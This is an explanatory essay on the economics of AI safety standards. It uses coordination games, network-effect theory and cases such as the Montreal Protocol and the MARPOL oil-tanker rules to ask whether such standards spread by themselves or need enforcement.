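# Do AI safety standards have network effects, or only compliance costs?

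## Standards that connect adopters and standards that restrain them

A standard is a published rule or specification that several parties can follow, whether or not the law requires them to. The design of a household electrical plug is a standard. A lamp maker who follows it can sell to every home with a matching socket, so the design becomes more worth following as more homes have that socket. A limit on what factories may discharge into a lake is also a standard, but its economics are nearly the opposite. A factory owner who obeys it pays for a filter, while the cleaner water benefits everyone on the shore, including rival owners who have not fitted one.

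Companies, governments and researchers have proposed many AI standards, including protocols that let AI agents work together, methods for evaluating models, formats for reporting incidents, rules on disclosing the computing power used in training, security features for chips, and safety duties. Which of these resemble the plug, and which resemble the discharge limit? The answer matters because a standard like the plug can spread without enforcement once enough parties follow it, while a costly duty usually cannot. A firm or state that follows a standard is an adopter, and one that does not is an outsider. An adopter's compliance cost is everything it spends or gives up to meet the standard, including lost time and sales.

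### Who writes standards, and how they come to bind

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) describes the bodies whose standards reach furthest. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have run a joint committee on digital technology since 1987. It has published about 3,000 standards, including the JPEG image format, and has a subcommittee for AI. National bodies, such as the British Standards Institution, appoint the experts who draft the text. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers best known for Ethernet and Wi-Fi, is easier to participate in because any interested person can join the working groups for its main series of AI standards. Companies also write specifications themselves, alone or through industry consortia and foundations, and sometimes pass them on to ISO later, as Adobe did with PDF.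 Cihon cautions that these private groups have no experience of monitoring or enforcing a standard around the world. This would be a serious handicap for a standard that restrains its adopters, such as a discharge limit, but not for one that connects them, such as a plug design.

Most of these documents are formally voluntary and get their force from treaties, laws and contracts. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires member states to use international standards where effective and appropriate ones exist. But the agreement has large gaps. It does not require states to regulate at all, it allows departures for urgent reasons of safety or national security, and it covers only products and the processes tied to them. National laws go further when they cite an ISO standard and make compliance compulsory. Buyers can also make standards binding. A project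 manager at the US Department of Defense can name a standard in a request for proposals, write it into the contract and judge the contractor's work against it, and large companies make similar demands of their suppliers. The label "voluntary" is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone would follow a standard without such pressure, which depends on what adopters gain from it.

### Direct and indirect network effects

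A standard has a network effect when adopters gain more from it as others use it too. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, began by observing that many products benefit each user more as the number of other users grows. Their first example is the telephone, which is worth more to its owner the more people it can reach. Economists call this effect direct because the benefit comes from the other users themselves.

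An indirect network effect reaches users through other goods. *One-Way Networks, Two-Way Networks, Compatibility, and Public Policy* (Economides and White, 1994) links direct effects to two-way networks and indirect effects to one-way networks. Telephones, railroads and the Internet are two-way networks, in which each new customer usually benefits the existing ones directly. Cash machines and television are one-way networks. Cardholders have no wish to connect to one another, but more cardholders make it worthwhile to install more machines, and all cardholders benefit from the greater variety and lower prices that follow. The household plug is similar, since a homeowner gains from the neighbours' sockets only because manufacturers respond to them. An indirect effect is therefore probably easier to overestimate than a direct one, because it depends on third parties noticing the growing demand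 and acting on it.

### The coordination game and the prisoner's dilemma

The plug and the discharge limit have different structures in game theory. In a coordination game, each party wants to do what the others do, so an agreement holds once they reach it. Suppose two manufacturers make appliances that must connect to each other. Maker 1 has already tooled up for plug A and Maker 2 for plug B. The payoffs are invented, and each cell lists Maker 1's first.

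| | Maker 2 uses plug A | Maker 2 uses plug B |
|---|---|---|
| **Maker 1 uses plug A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Maker 1 uses plug B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The makers disagree about which plug is better and may argue over it for years. But once both use plug A, switching alone would cut Maker 2's payoff from 2 to 0, so nobody has to inspect its factory to keep it from switching.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all contributed. Two factories on the same lake are in this position if a filter costs its owner 3 and makes the water cleaner by an amount worth 2 to each factory.

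| | Factory 2 filters | Factory 2 does not filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Factory 1 filters** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Factory 1 does not filter** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whether or not Factory 2 has a filter, the owner of Factory 1 gains 1 by going without one, because he saves 3 and loses 2. The same is true for the owner of Factory 2, so both end up with 0 when they could each have had 1 by filtering. A promise to filter doesn't change this, because each owner still gains by breaking it. A fine of more than 1 for discharging, or a certificate worth more than 1 to whoever earns it, would change the outcome.

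Stein (1982), in *Coordination and Collaboration*, applied this to agreements between states. Coordination is self-enforcing, and a convention is enough to bring it about. Collaboration, Stein's term for cooperation in situations like the prisoner's dilemma, needs arrangements for detecting cheating and securing compliance. Stein counts an agreement as self-enforcing only if defecting harms the defector immediately, and the harm comes from the defection itself rather than from how others respond. A common plug standard meets this test because a maker who abandons it is worse off at once, but an arms treaty that a state keeps for fear of retaliation does not. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, likewise objected to treating the prisoner's dilemma as the single model of cooperation, since coordination problems have very different properties.

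*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) argues that states face both games in sequence. They first bargain over the terms of a treaty, which resembles a coordination game because almost any treaty can be written in many ways and states disagree about which version they want. They then have to enforce the result, which resembles a prisoner's dilemma. If states expect to deal with one another for a long time, enforcement becomes easier because retaliation is a better deterrent to cheating, but agreement becomes harder because each state will live with the terms for longer and so has more reason to hold out for favourable ones.

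This is a good argument against sorting whole fields, such as trade or arms control, into one game or the other, but it is weaker against distinguishing between individual standards. Fearon accepts that a few agreements, such as air traffic control guidelines, may largely enforce themselves, and the table of plugs already includes a disagreement over terms. The plug and the filter differ in whether an enforcement problem remains once that disagreement is settled.

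### From externalities to AI standards

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance* (a working paper, published in a journal in 2001), used the two games to classify standards. An externality is an effect of one party's choice on others. Traditional "Pigovian" externalities (after the economist Arthur Pigou), such as pollution, have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, while network externalities have that of a coordination game. Abbott and Snidal also distinguish physical or technological externalities from those that arise in the making of public policy. For instance, two states that write conflicting product rules burden every exporter who has to satisfy both. Each of the four combinations of these categories typically calls for its own mix of private and public governance, at a national, regional or global level.

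Cihon applied this scheme to AI, keeping the contrast between externalities but replacing the other distinction. Parties have their own reasons to keep to "network standards", so these may need an institution to establish them but not to maintain them. "Enforced standards" need institutions for both. His second distinction is between standards for products and standards for management processes. For each combination, the table pairs an established example with an IEEE project on AI that was under way in January 2019.

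| | Product | Process |
|---|---|---|
| **Network** | Wi-Fi connection protocols; for AI, benchmarks for the accuracy of facial recognition | Information security management (ISO/IEC 27001); for AI, methods for addressing algorithmic bias |
| **Enforced** | Forest Stewardship Council certification of sustainably sourced paper; for AI, fail-safe design | Environmental management (ISO 14001); for AI, certification of how employers govern data |

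Some of these placements are questionable. Cihon puts information security management in the network row partly because process standards can pass on best practices that make a firm more competitive. But a firm with safer servers benefits even if no other firm follows the standard, so the benefit is private rather than a network effect. It is also not obvious that a developer who checks a model for bias gains anything when competitors use the same method. The network row seems to hold standards that firms would adopt willingly for various reasons, including but not limited to network effects.

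A standard can also be enforced by a reward that only adopters can collect, instead of a fine. Certification under ISO 14001 can cost more than $100,000 per facility, and firms pay for it to gain a better reputation with environmental regulators. This works like the certificate in the lake example.

Cihon's main prediction concerns enforced process standards. The further an activity is from ordinary market transactions, he argues, the harder it is to create incentives for a standard without outside intervention. Basic AI research is far from the market, so he thought a process standard for its safety was unlikely to develop without a concerted effort by the AI community. This is plausible, because a product's buyer can ask for a certificate but an experiment has no buyer, and the WTO agreement does not cover fundamental research. Safety standards for medical equipment, road vehicles and industrial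 robots have spread internationally, but they do not apply directly to cutting-edge research.

The prediction dates from 2019 and rests on incentives and precedent rather than on data about laboratories. It fits what Cihon observed of their behaviour at the time, when Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations taking part in the US committee linked to the ISO/IEC work on AI. Cihon proposed starting small, with a checklist for researchers to complete before an experiment. Third-party certification might follow, perhaps backed by real-time monitoring of who uses large amounts of computing hardware.

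### Firms and states as adopters

The adopters so far have mostly been firms. States adopt standards too, for example by writing them into law, and the same standard can benefit one and not the other. Suppose the two factories are in different countries, each beside a town whose residents value their own factory's filter at a further 2. An owner who installs a filter still loses, since 2 − 3 = −1, but the country as a whole gains, since 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. Its government therefore has reason to require the filter whatever the neighbouring country does.

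Verdier (2012), in *The Choice between Formal and Informal governance*, bases a theory of international regimes on whether an activity harms people at home as well as abroad. If it does, the domestic victims press their own government, which may curb the activity without waiting for a treaty. A formal treaty may even be harder to obtain in such cases, because the issue divides the legislature that would have to ratify it. If the harm is purely cross-border, there are no domestic victims to press for action. Each government then wants the others to stop, and only a binding agreement with penalties is likely to achieve that. Verdier uses the history of trade and currency policy to test the theory's plausibility, not its validity, and the mechanism depends on victims knowing that they are victims and organising. Still, the theory suggests that a single state might find it worthwhile to adopt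 a safety rule that no AI firm would adopt alone, if enough of the harm it prevents would fall on that state's own population.

The reverse case, where a standard benefits firms but not states, occurs in telecommunications. With a single worldwide radio standard for 5G, equipment makers could expect a global market. But companies that own patents in a standard collect income from everyone who uses it, and governments care which countries those companies come from. Cihon reports that the US committee that screens foreign investment acted against a foreign takeover of the chip designer Qualcomm because it was concerned that China would gain influence over the 5G standard. Some observers have similarly argued that China kept its national standards for cloud computing and industrial software different from international ones to support domestic industry. Foreign suppliers would presumably have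 preferred a single standard.

Whether rival states would all join a standard depends heavily on whether it connects them or restrains them. With a connecting standard, they need little trust. Once adoption passes the tipping point, above which joining benefits a state even without enforcement, a state that leaves mainly hurts itself. But different groups of states may still settle on different standards, as Europe and the United States did when they used incompatible 3G standards for years. With a restraining standard, each rival does best when the others are bound and it is free, so each will want proof that the others comply. Verdier cites the Cold War as an example of a purely cross-border problem, in which each side was united at home and no domestic group pressed for restraint.

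By early 2019 both the United States and China had named international AI standards as a priority. Cihon explains that rivals would join the same committees because the industries of states that stay away may lose out if another state shapes a standard around its own companies' products. This gives states a strong reason to help draft standards, but no reason to accept costly limits on their own developers.

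## How to tell whether a standard has a network effect

Many standards combine features of the plug and the lake filter. Suppose the factory owners agree on a common way to measure what they discharge. Owners who use it can share laboratories and instruments, so it becomes cheaper as more join. But the measurements also help everyone who drinks from the lake, including owners who measure nothing. To classify a standard like this, we have to compare what each new adopter does for other adopters with what it does for outsiders.

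### The adoption incentive and the tipping point

Suppose that n other actors already follow a standard. They may be firms or states, as long as they are all one or all the other. An actor that adopts the standard too gets

a + bn − c

and an outsider gets

dn.

In these formulas:

- a is what the standard is worth to an adopter when nobody else follows it;
- b is what each other adopter adds to an adopter's payoff;
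- c is the compliance cost;
- d is what each adopter adds to an outsider's payoff.

The adoption incentive is the adopter's payoff minus the outsider's:

a − c + (b − d)n.

If a is greater than c, adopting pays even for an actor that does it alone, like the firm that makes its own servers safer. If a is less than c, adopting pays only once enough others have joined, and only if b is greater than d. The tipping point is the number of other adopters at which the incentive reaches zero:

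(c − a)/(b − d).

The lake filter had no tipping point because the incentive to install it didn't depend on what the other owner did. It cost 3 and was worth 2 to each factory, so a, b and d were all 2, and the incentive was always 2 − 3 = −1.

Each row of the table has ten actors, with a = 2, b = 2 and c = 10. The rows differ only in how much of the benefit reaches outsiders.

| Value of d | Adoption incentive | Tipping point | Each actor's payoff if all ten adopt | Payoff of an actor that leaves the other nine |
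|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2n − 8 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5n − 8 | 16 | 10 | 13.5 |
| 2 | −8 | none | 10 | 18 |

When d is 0, the outcome is stable only if none of the ten actors follow the standard or all of them do. Nobody wants to go first, because a lone adopter loses 8, and once all ten have adopted, nobody wants to leave, because leaving means falling from 10 to 0. If six adopt, each has five others and gains 2, so they would stay and the remaining four would want to join them. If only three adopt, each has two others and loses 4, so they would give up. A government or industry body that wanted the standard to spread might have to push the first few actors to adopt it, but after that the others would join without being pushed.

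When d is 1.5, the incentive to adopt still rises with every adopter, but the tipping point is 16 and each actor has at most nine others. All ten would be better off with the standard than without it, yet any one of them could get 13.5 by leaving. The standard therefore has a network effect, but the actors still face a prisoner's dilemma. The network effect does reduce the fine needed to keep everyone in, to just over 3.5 from just over 8 when d is 2. With the same payoffs, eighteen actors could sustain the standard without a fine, because each would have seventeen others. A standard of this kind might therefore hold among hundreds of software companies but fail among a handful of leading AI developers.

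When d is 2, outsiders gain as much from each adopter as adopters do, and the incentive stays at −8 however many join.

### Why a more valuable standard may be no more attractive

In all three rows, an adopter's payoff rises from −8 to 10 as the other nine join, so the three standards look identical to anyone who considers only adopters. The most common mistake in arguments about network effects is to conclude from adopters' payoffs alone that a standard would spread by itself once it became popular.

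Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, require two things of a network effect. Each adoption must benefit other adopters (the "total effect") and increase others' incentive to adopt (the "marginal effect"). In their model, b is the benefit of an adoption to other adopters and d is its benefit to non-adopters, and b must be greater than both zero and d. They observe that definitions in the literature often mention only the total effect, which caused no problems in the markets economists first studied. A household without a telephone gets nothing from its neighbours' telephones, so d is about zero and any positive b is enough. When non-adopters use a rival product with its own network, d is negative, so any positive b is still enough. For example, as music lovers moved to compact discs, vinyl records became harder to find, which gave the remaining record buyers another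 reason to switch.

The shortcut fails when the benefits reach outsiders, as a safety standard's benefits usually should. If d is greater than b, each new adopter even makes adoption less attractive. Farrell and Klemperer's example is a group of firms that could raise prices by producing less. Each firm that cuts its output helps the others that have cut theirs, but it also gives them a reason to produce more and profit from the higher price.

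*The Global Climate Game* (Heijmans 2022) models a choice between fossil fuels and renewable energy in which both kinds of benefit are present. Each player who chooses renewables improves the environment for everyone and makes renewables cheaper for the others who use them. Fossil fuel users also enjoy the environmental benefit of other players' choices, so it cancels out when Heijmans subtracts one payoff from the other. That benefit therefore gives a self-interested player no additional reason to choose renewables. Only the falling cost makes the incentive rise with adoption.

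### Three questions for any proposed standard

A standard has a network effect if the incentive to adopt it rises as more organizations adopt it. Testing for this takes evidence about outsiders as well as adopters. Rapid growth is weak evidence, since a product may be popular because it is good. Brynjolfsson and Kemerer, whom Farrell and Klemperer cite, estimated that a large base of existing users accounted for up to 30% of the price of the leading spreadsheet program in the late 1980s. But such estimates may reflect unmeasured quality rather than a network effect. A standard that hardly anyone has adopted offers no such data, so the case for a network effect has to rest on a mechanism. The mechanism must let an adopter do something when ten others have joined that it could not do when there were two, and that an outsider still cannot do.

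One test for a network effect is whether the incentive to adopt the standard would still rise with the number of adopters if they never penalised outsiders. Economists use the term strategic complementarity whenever the incentive to adopt rises with the number of adopters, whatever the cause. A network effect is one cause. *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Narita and Wagner, 2017) mentions two others, a concern for fairness and trade sanctions against states that stay out of a treaty. Market-access pressure works like sanctions, and may partly explain why equipment rules for oil tankers become more attractive to owners as more ports apply them.

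Penalties appear in the model as a negative d. Suppose each adopter adds nothing to other adopters' payoffs (b = 0) but lowers each outsider's payoff by 1 (d = −1), with a and c as before. The tipping point is 8, so adoption by all ten is stable. But each actor then gets a payoff of −8, whereas each would get 0 if all of them ignored the standard. Ordinary competition can have a similar result. Farrell and Klemperer describe merchants who accept a credit card partly because they would otherwise lose customers to rivals who do. Each merchant has more reason to accept the card as more rivals accept it, but the merchants as a group may not gain if most shoppers already carry one and spend no more because of it.

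*Does the gain come from the safety content, or only from the shared format?* A plug standard might also require a fuse, but a maker who leaves out the fuse saves money and still has a plug that fits every socket. In the example with d = 0, suppose that 4 of the compliance cost of 10 pays for a shared format and 6 for a safety measure, and that adopters benefit only from the format. If all ten comply, each gets 10. An actor that kept the format but dropped the safety measure would get 16. The network effect would then spread the format without the safety measure, unless the format didn't work without it or other adopters could see that it was missing and refuse to connect.

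### How far the concept stretches

Some economists think their colleagues have used these ideas far too freely. In *Network Externality*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1994) accept that network effects are important but distinguish them from network externalities, which are market failures. They argue that the externalities are "theoretically fragile and empirically undocumented".

In a companion paper, Liebowitz and Margolis argue that many supposed externalities are only changes in price. When more people buy shoes, leather may become more expensive, so each new buyer imposes a cost on the others. But the leather suppliers gain what the shoe buyers lose, so there is no net loss. The same reasoning applies in reverse when growing computer sales make chips cheaper, provided that the chip market works properly. If these price changes counted as externalities, almost every product with rising or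 falling costs would count as a network in need of a tax or a subsidy. Some of the remaining effects are real but need no government action, because a firm that owns a network can charge less to people whose membership benefits the rest, and members can make agreements among themselves.

Page and Lopatka (1997) report in *Network Externalities* that Katz and Shapiro later accepted the distinction between network effects and network externalities, but maintained that true externalities are more common than Liebowitz and Margolis suggest. The disagreement is mainly about whether governments should correct markets, and a firm's incentive to adopt a standard does not depend on who is right. If certification becomes cheaper because many firms buy it, a firm has more reason to get certified, even if the saving comes out of the certifiers' profits.

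But the criticism is a useful warning against assuming that popularity always lowers costs. If adopters all need the same few auditors, each new one may drive up the fees the others pay, which lowers b and could make it negative. Farrell and Klemperer add that an indirect network effect requires more than buyers liking to have more sellers and sellers liking to have more buyers, since that is true of ordinary markets too. The larger market also has to be more efficient, for example because it supports a greater variety of products.

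### Who counts as part of the network

The number n should include everyone an adopter can connect with, which may not be the same as everyone who officially follows the standard. In Katz and Shapiro's model, compatibility determines the size of a network, because two firms' customers belong to the same network only if the firms' products work together.

Firms can become compatible by agreeing on a standard, or one of them can build an adapter. In the 1960s, Honeywell wrote a program that let its mainframes run software written for IBM's. Adapters can make the test misleading. An outsider with a good adapter gets most of what adopters get, so d rises towards b and the network effect seems to disappear. But the outsider has joined the network by a cheaper route, so it makes more sense to count it as an adopter with a lower c.

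The actors in the example are identical, but real firms often disagree about whether they want to be compatible. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society, because smaller rivals would take some of their customers. Small firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when it would leave society worse off. Every firm that is to be compatible must agree to a common standard, so a large firm can block one unless the others can pay it to agree. It is less able to block an adapter, because a rival can build one alone.

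The firms as a group may also do too little to make their products compatible. When the costs of compatibility are fixed, any move to full compatibility that increases the industry's total profit also benefits society, but the firms may pass up other moves that would benefit society because customers receive part of the gain. If only some firms make their products compatible, they may do so too much, because they ignore the losses of the firms left out.

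Suppose that one of the ten actors dominates its market and would lose customers worth 12 by adopting the standard, which raises its compliance cost from 10 to 22. With d = 0, its incentive to adopt is 2 − 22 + 18 = −2 even if all nine others adopt. The nine would still adopt, since each gains 8 when the other eight do, but their standard would not include the most important firm. An estimate of the tipping point based on an average firm would miss this.

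### Stuck with no standard, or with a worse one

A strong network effect does not guarantee that a group will agree on a standard, or on a good one. Farrell and Klemperer call it splintering when several small networks survive although everyone would prefer one large one. This could happen if five of the ten actors used format A and five used format B, with the same payoffs as in the d = 0 case and a one-off cost of 3 for changing formats. Each actor would share its format with four others and have a payoff of 0. An actor that moved from B to A alone would share a format with five others and gain 2, which is less than the cost of moving. If all five B users moved together, each would gain 10 at a cost of 3, but they stay on B because nobody can move the whole group.

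The fax machine was invented in 1843, but incompatible systems held it back for more than a century, until the industry agreed on a standard in the late 1970s. Stereo AM radio spread slowly in the United States after the government declined to choose between several similar systems. Radio stations could have chosen one together, but they feared breaking antitrust law. Any standard that requires competitors to coordinate could face the same difficulty.

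Replacing an old standard is even harder if users have to switch gradually. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) showed that early switchers suffer disproportionately from incompatibility, since most of the people they deal with still use the old standard. A group may therefore keep a standard that it would be better off replacing, which the paper calls "excess inertia". Users may also switch too readily because they ignore the harm to those who stay with the old standard. The group then changes standards when it would have been better off not doing so, which the paper calls "excess momentum".

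The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known example of a standard said to have survived despite being inferior. The economic historian Paul David argued that it won through small historical accidents, while Liebowitz and Margolis deny that anyone has shown it to be substantially worse than the alternatives. Farrell and Klemperer point out that even a small disadvantage would be evidence of a network effect, because people learning to type have no old habits to overcome and still choose QWERTY. If it were 5% slower and they typed for a fifth of their working time, the network effect would have to be worth at least 1% of their earnings to explain the choice. The 5% is an assumption, and the two sides disagree about how large the disadvantage is. But the calculation suggests that a fairly small network effect can keep a standard in place for generations.

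### Slow adoption and uncertain expectations

Narita and Wagner show that when adoption takes time, having enough early adopters to reach the tipping point may not determine whether others follow. In the simpler of their two models, some states can immediately adopt a new technology for cutting pollution, others can adopt it only later, and none can abandon it after adopting it.

Suppose that three of the ten actors can adopt a standard this year and the other seven next year, again with d = 0. Each of the three loses 4 this year. Next year, each of them gains 10 if all seven follow and loses another 4 if none do. Each of the seven gains by following only if at least two of the other six also follow. The early adopters therefore have to guess both what the later ones will want and what they will expect of one another.

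In the second model, states can switch in either direction at any time, but switching costs more when many do it at once, so they move in batches. Two patterns are possible. In the first, the starting level of adoption decides the outcome, and adoption becomes universal if it starts above the tipping point and dies out if it starts below. In the second, either outcome is possible from a range of starting levels, depending on what states expect. This happens when states are patient, switching costs are low and the network effect is strong, because the future then matters more to states than the immediate cost of switching. A stronger network effect can therefore make the outcome harder to predict.

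The formula that separates the two patterns suggests that expectations would often matter. With a discount rate of 5% per period, the starting point alone decides the outcome only if switching is extremely expensive. If all states switched in a single period, the cost to each would have to be at least 1,600 times what it saves per period when all the others use the technology too, rather than none of them. The model treats all states as identical, so the figure is only rough. Narita and Wagner conclude that a distant, non-binding target, such as the Paris Agreement's 2°C warming limit, may be useful because it gives states a reason to expect that others will eventually join. This is an interpretation of the agreement rather than a test of its effects.

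Heijmans examines uncertainty about the benefits themselves. If each player has only a rough private estimate of how much renewables help the environment, and knows that others' estimates differ, the game has one equilibrium instead of two. In some cases it is the worse one, and players stay with fossil fuels even though they would all be better off switching together.

A calculation with the ten actors shows why. Suppose an actor has no idea what the others will do and considers every number of other adopters from zero to nine equally likely, so it expects 4.5. With d = 0 and a compliance cost of 10, its expected gain from adopting is 9 − 8 = 1, so it adopts. If the cost is 11.5, it expects to lose 0.5 and stays out, even though universal adoption would give each actor a gain of 8.5.

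Heijmans proposes a subsidy that depends on how many others adopt. With a cost of 11.5, a government could promise to cover any adopter's loss and add a small bonus. It would pay slightly more than 9.5 to a lone adopter, slightly more than 1.5 to an adopter with four others, and nothing to an adopter with five or more others. Each actor would then be better off adopting whatever the others did, so all ten would adopt and the government would owe nothing. The actors have to believe the promise, and the government has to be able to pay if some of them stay out anyway. Farrell and Klemperer describe such contracts as promising in theory but little used. If d were 2, the same promise would cost the government more than 9.5 for each of the ten adopters, because each would lose by adopting even if all the others did too.

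## Other reasons why standards spread

ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, does not connect one factory with another, but ISO's survey counted more than 500,000 valid certificates for it at the end of 2022. The survey also counted about 70,000 for ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security. A costly standard can therefore become common, though these counts don't explain why.

Several causes of wide adoption are easy to mistake for a network effect. Adopters may shut non-adopters out of their markets. A certificate may impress buyers or regulators, and a single rule may save a firm from meeting many different ones. A standard may also become cheaper to follow as know-how accumulates. The cause matters because a standard that spreads through pressure will probably stop spreading when the pressure ends.

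### Access to adopters' markets

Market-access pressure spreads a standard when adopters refuse to trade with outsiders or admit their products. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is a clear example among states. It bans trade between parties and non-parties in ozone-depleting chemicals and in products that contain them (Barrett, 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*). The parties never had to impose the ban because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because production would have moved to non-parties without the ban, so the parties had their own reasons to carry it out.

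Even for the Montreal Protocol, trade was not the only cause. By July 2007, rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into a fund that covers developing countries' compliance costs. Narita and Wagner suggest that once the market for substitutes was large enough, DuPont and other producers stood to earn more from them than from the old chemicals, so they preferred a treaty that every state joined.

A trade penalty can create a tipping point even if outsiders get all of a standard's benefits. With d = 2, the ten actors from the previous section have an adoption incentive of −8 however many join. If the actors are states and each adopter restricts trade with outsiders, costing each outsider 1.5, the incentive becomes 1.5n − 8, where n is the number of others that have joined. Adopting is then worthwhile once six others have joined, or seven if the restrictions also cost an adopter 0.5 for each remaining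 outsider. Once all ten have joined, the restrictions cost nobody anything and no state wants to leave. But if the states dropped the threat of restrictions, each would again gain 8 by leaving.

The best evidence of market-access pressure would come from adopters reopening their markets to non-adopters. If non-adopters kept joining anyway, something else must have attracted them. Without such an event, we can look at which firms adopt the standard. Pressure should work first on firms that export to adopters' markets, and hardly at all on firms that sell only at home, however popular the standard is worldwide. Some exporters may follow the standard only for the goods they export, which would make little sense if it made all their products more useful.

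### Oil tankers

The equipment standard for oil tankers is harder to classify. Until the 1950s, after delivering its cargo, a tanker filled some of its empty tanks with seawater as ballast, washed out the others, and discharged the oily water before reaching port. Mitchell (1995) estimates in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* that the oil left in the tanks was 0.4% of the cargo, or 400 tons for an average tanker. Tankers released a million tons or more each year.

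Governments took half a century to find an effective response to oil pollution from ships. They negotiated an agreement in 1926 that nobody signed, another in 1935 that never took effect, and a treaty in 1954 that took effect but changed little. In the 1970s they tried again with the *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, 1973*, known as MARPOL. Its rules, which took effect in 1983, limit discharges and also require equipment. Large tankers built after 1982 must have separate ballast tanks and a system for washing cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater. *Vessel-Source Pollution* (Ringbom, 2023) reports that by June 2021, the 160 states that had accepted the oil rules accounted for 99% of the world's shipping tonnage.

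Barrett says network effects helped the tanker standards spread. In Narita and Wagner's summary of his earlier book on environmental treaties, tanker owners gain more from the new equipment as more ports comply, so they favour wider participation once a critical number of countries take part. But Barrett's 2008 article also offers a simpler explanation, that equipment rules were much easier to enforce than limits on discharges. Narita and Wagner say only that network effects "have been alleged" to play a role in such treaties.

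Tanker owners probably installed separate ballast tanks mainly to keep their access to ports. A separate tank works equally well whether or not other ships have one. Mitchell reports that the tanks added $5 million to the cost of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, and gave the owner no economic benefit. Careful handling of the oil, by contrast, could save $17,000 per voyage. If ports could not detain or exclude ships, an owner would therefore lose money by installing the tanks even if every other tanker had them.

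As more states adopt the standard, a tanker without the equipment can use fewer ports. Suppose, for illustration, that access to each of ten ports is worth $1 million to an owner over a ship's lifetime, and that the tanks cost $5 million. Ignoring the cost per voyage, the owner will buy the tanks once more than five ports require them. This is a tipping point, but buying the tanks only lets the owner avoid a loss.

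Ports can apply this pressure because, as Ringbom explains, foreign ships have no general right under international law to enter them. Owners cannot escape it by registering their ships in a country outside the convention, since Article 5 requires parties to give such ships "no more favourable treatment". If a ship has no valid certificate, the port state must keep it in port until it can sail without an unreasonable threat to the sea, but may let it go to the nearest suitable repair yard.

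The case for a network effect is better among states. A single state that turned away ordinary tankers might have had to pay much more for its oil. Once most of the world's tankers have the equipment, the same rule costs a state little, even if nobody punishes states that stay out. Member states must also accept one another's certificates, and their inspectors are normally limited to checking that a certificate is valid. Joining therefore gets a state's ships easier treatment in every other member's ports, a benefit that grows with membership. But the certificate would be worth little if ports did not check for it, so this second effect depends on pressure from ports.

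The hydrogen-powered container ships that Barrett proposes would need fuel at the ports they visit, whereas tankers with separate ballast tanks need nothing comparable. A hydrogen ship would therefore become more useful as more ports supplied hydrogen, even if none of them banned other ships. Barrett also proposes such bans, so both the fuel supply and the bans would help hydrogen ships spread.

A few powerful states also had a large influence. Most shipping states objected to the equipment rules, and Mitchell says they agreed largely to avert an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost more. The United States required double hulls anyway in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez spill, and the European Union later sped up its timetable for them after two tankers sank off its Atlantic coast. A model with ten identical states does not represent these differences in power. If the largest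 importers together control enough of the market, they can bring shipowners to the tipping point without waiting for other states.

MARPOL's limits on discharges allow a rough comparison, because they belong to the same treaty. Oil companies generally supported them because they were cheaper than equipment. But an inspector in any port can see whether a ship has the right tanks, while detecting a discharge at sea often takes an aircraft or a patrol ship. Ringbom adds that a port state has clearer legal authority over a ship's fixed features than over what its crew did elsewhere. In 2002 the OECD cited an estimate that illegal routine discharges released more than eight times as much oil each year as the Exxon Valdez had. The estimate covers more than tankers, so it does not measure how well the tanker limits worked, but it suggests that wide membership was not enough to make operators obey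 rules that ports could not easily check.

Port access probably explains most of what owners did, but its effect on states is less clear. One could compare the dates on which states joined with the share of the world's tankers that already complied and the share of each state's own fleet that relied on members' ports. A network effect would be the more likely cause if states joined mainly as worldwide compliance rose, whereas pressure would be more likely if reliance on members' ports better predicted their decisions.

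### Certifying countries for AI safety

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using market access in the same way for AI. An International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than firms, for meeting minimum standards of oversight. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The proposal is modelled partly on the organisation that oversees MARPOL. It does not cover military AI.

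Certification could eventually require a country to enforce these bans itself. A state that traded with outsiders would then risk losing its own certificate. States usually have to coordinate to enforce rules, but under this arrangement they would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing them. This is a clever answer to the problem of who will take on the burden of punishing others, but it only works once the certificate is worth having. Trager and colleagues accept that the scheme may have to start with a small group of states.

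Customs officers would find the import ban much harder to apply than a rule about tanks, because a car designed with the help of an uncertified model looks the same as any other car. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators faced a similar problem. They originally intended to ban products made using ozone-depleting chemicals, as well as products containing them, but dropped the idea when experts judged it impracticable. Controls on chips are more promising in this respect because chips are physical objects, but such controls put little pressure on a country that can make its own chips.

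Barrett's doubts about trade restrictions in climate policy also apply to AI. Threats become less credible as they become more severe, and countries that regard the rules as unfair may retaliate. Banning imports from a minor producer of AI that stayed out would do little harm to the certified countries. Banning imports from a leading producer might force them to give up products that their own firms depend on.

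### Certificates as signals, and one rule instead of many

A buyer usually cannot see how a supplier manages its waste or protects its data, but a certificate from an outside auditor provides some evidence. In the model, this benefit is part of *a*, since even a lone adopter gets it. It may be largest for the first adopters, because a certificate stops distinguishing its holders once everyone has one. If the incentive to get certified shrinks as certificates become common, that suggests the certificate works as a signal.

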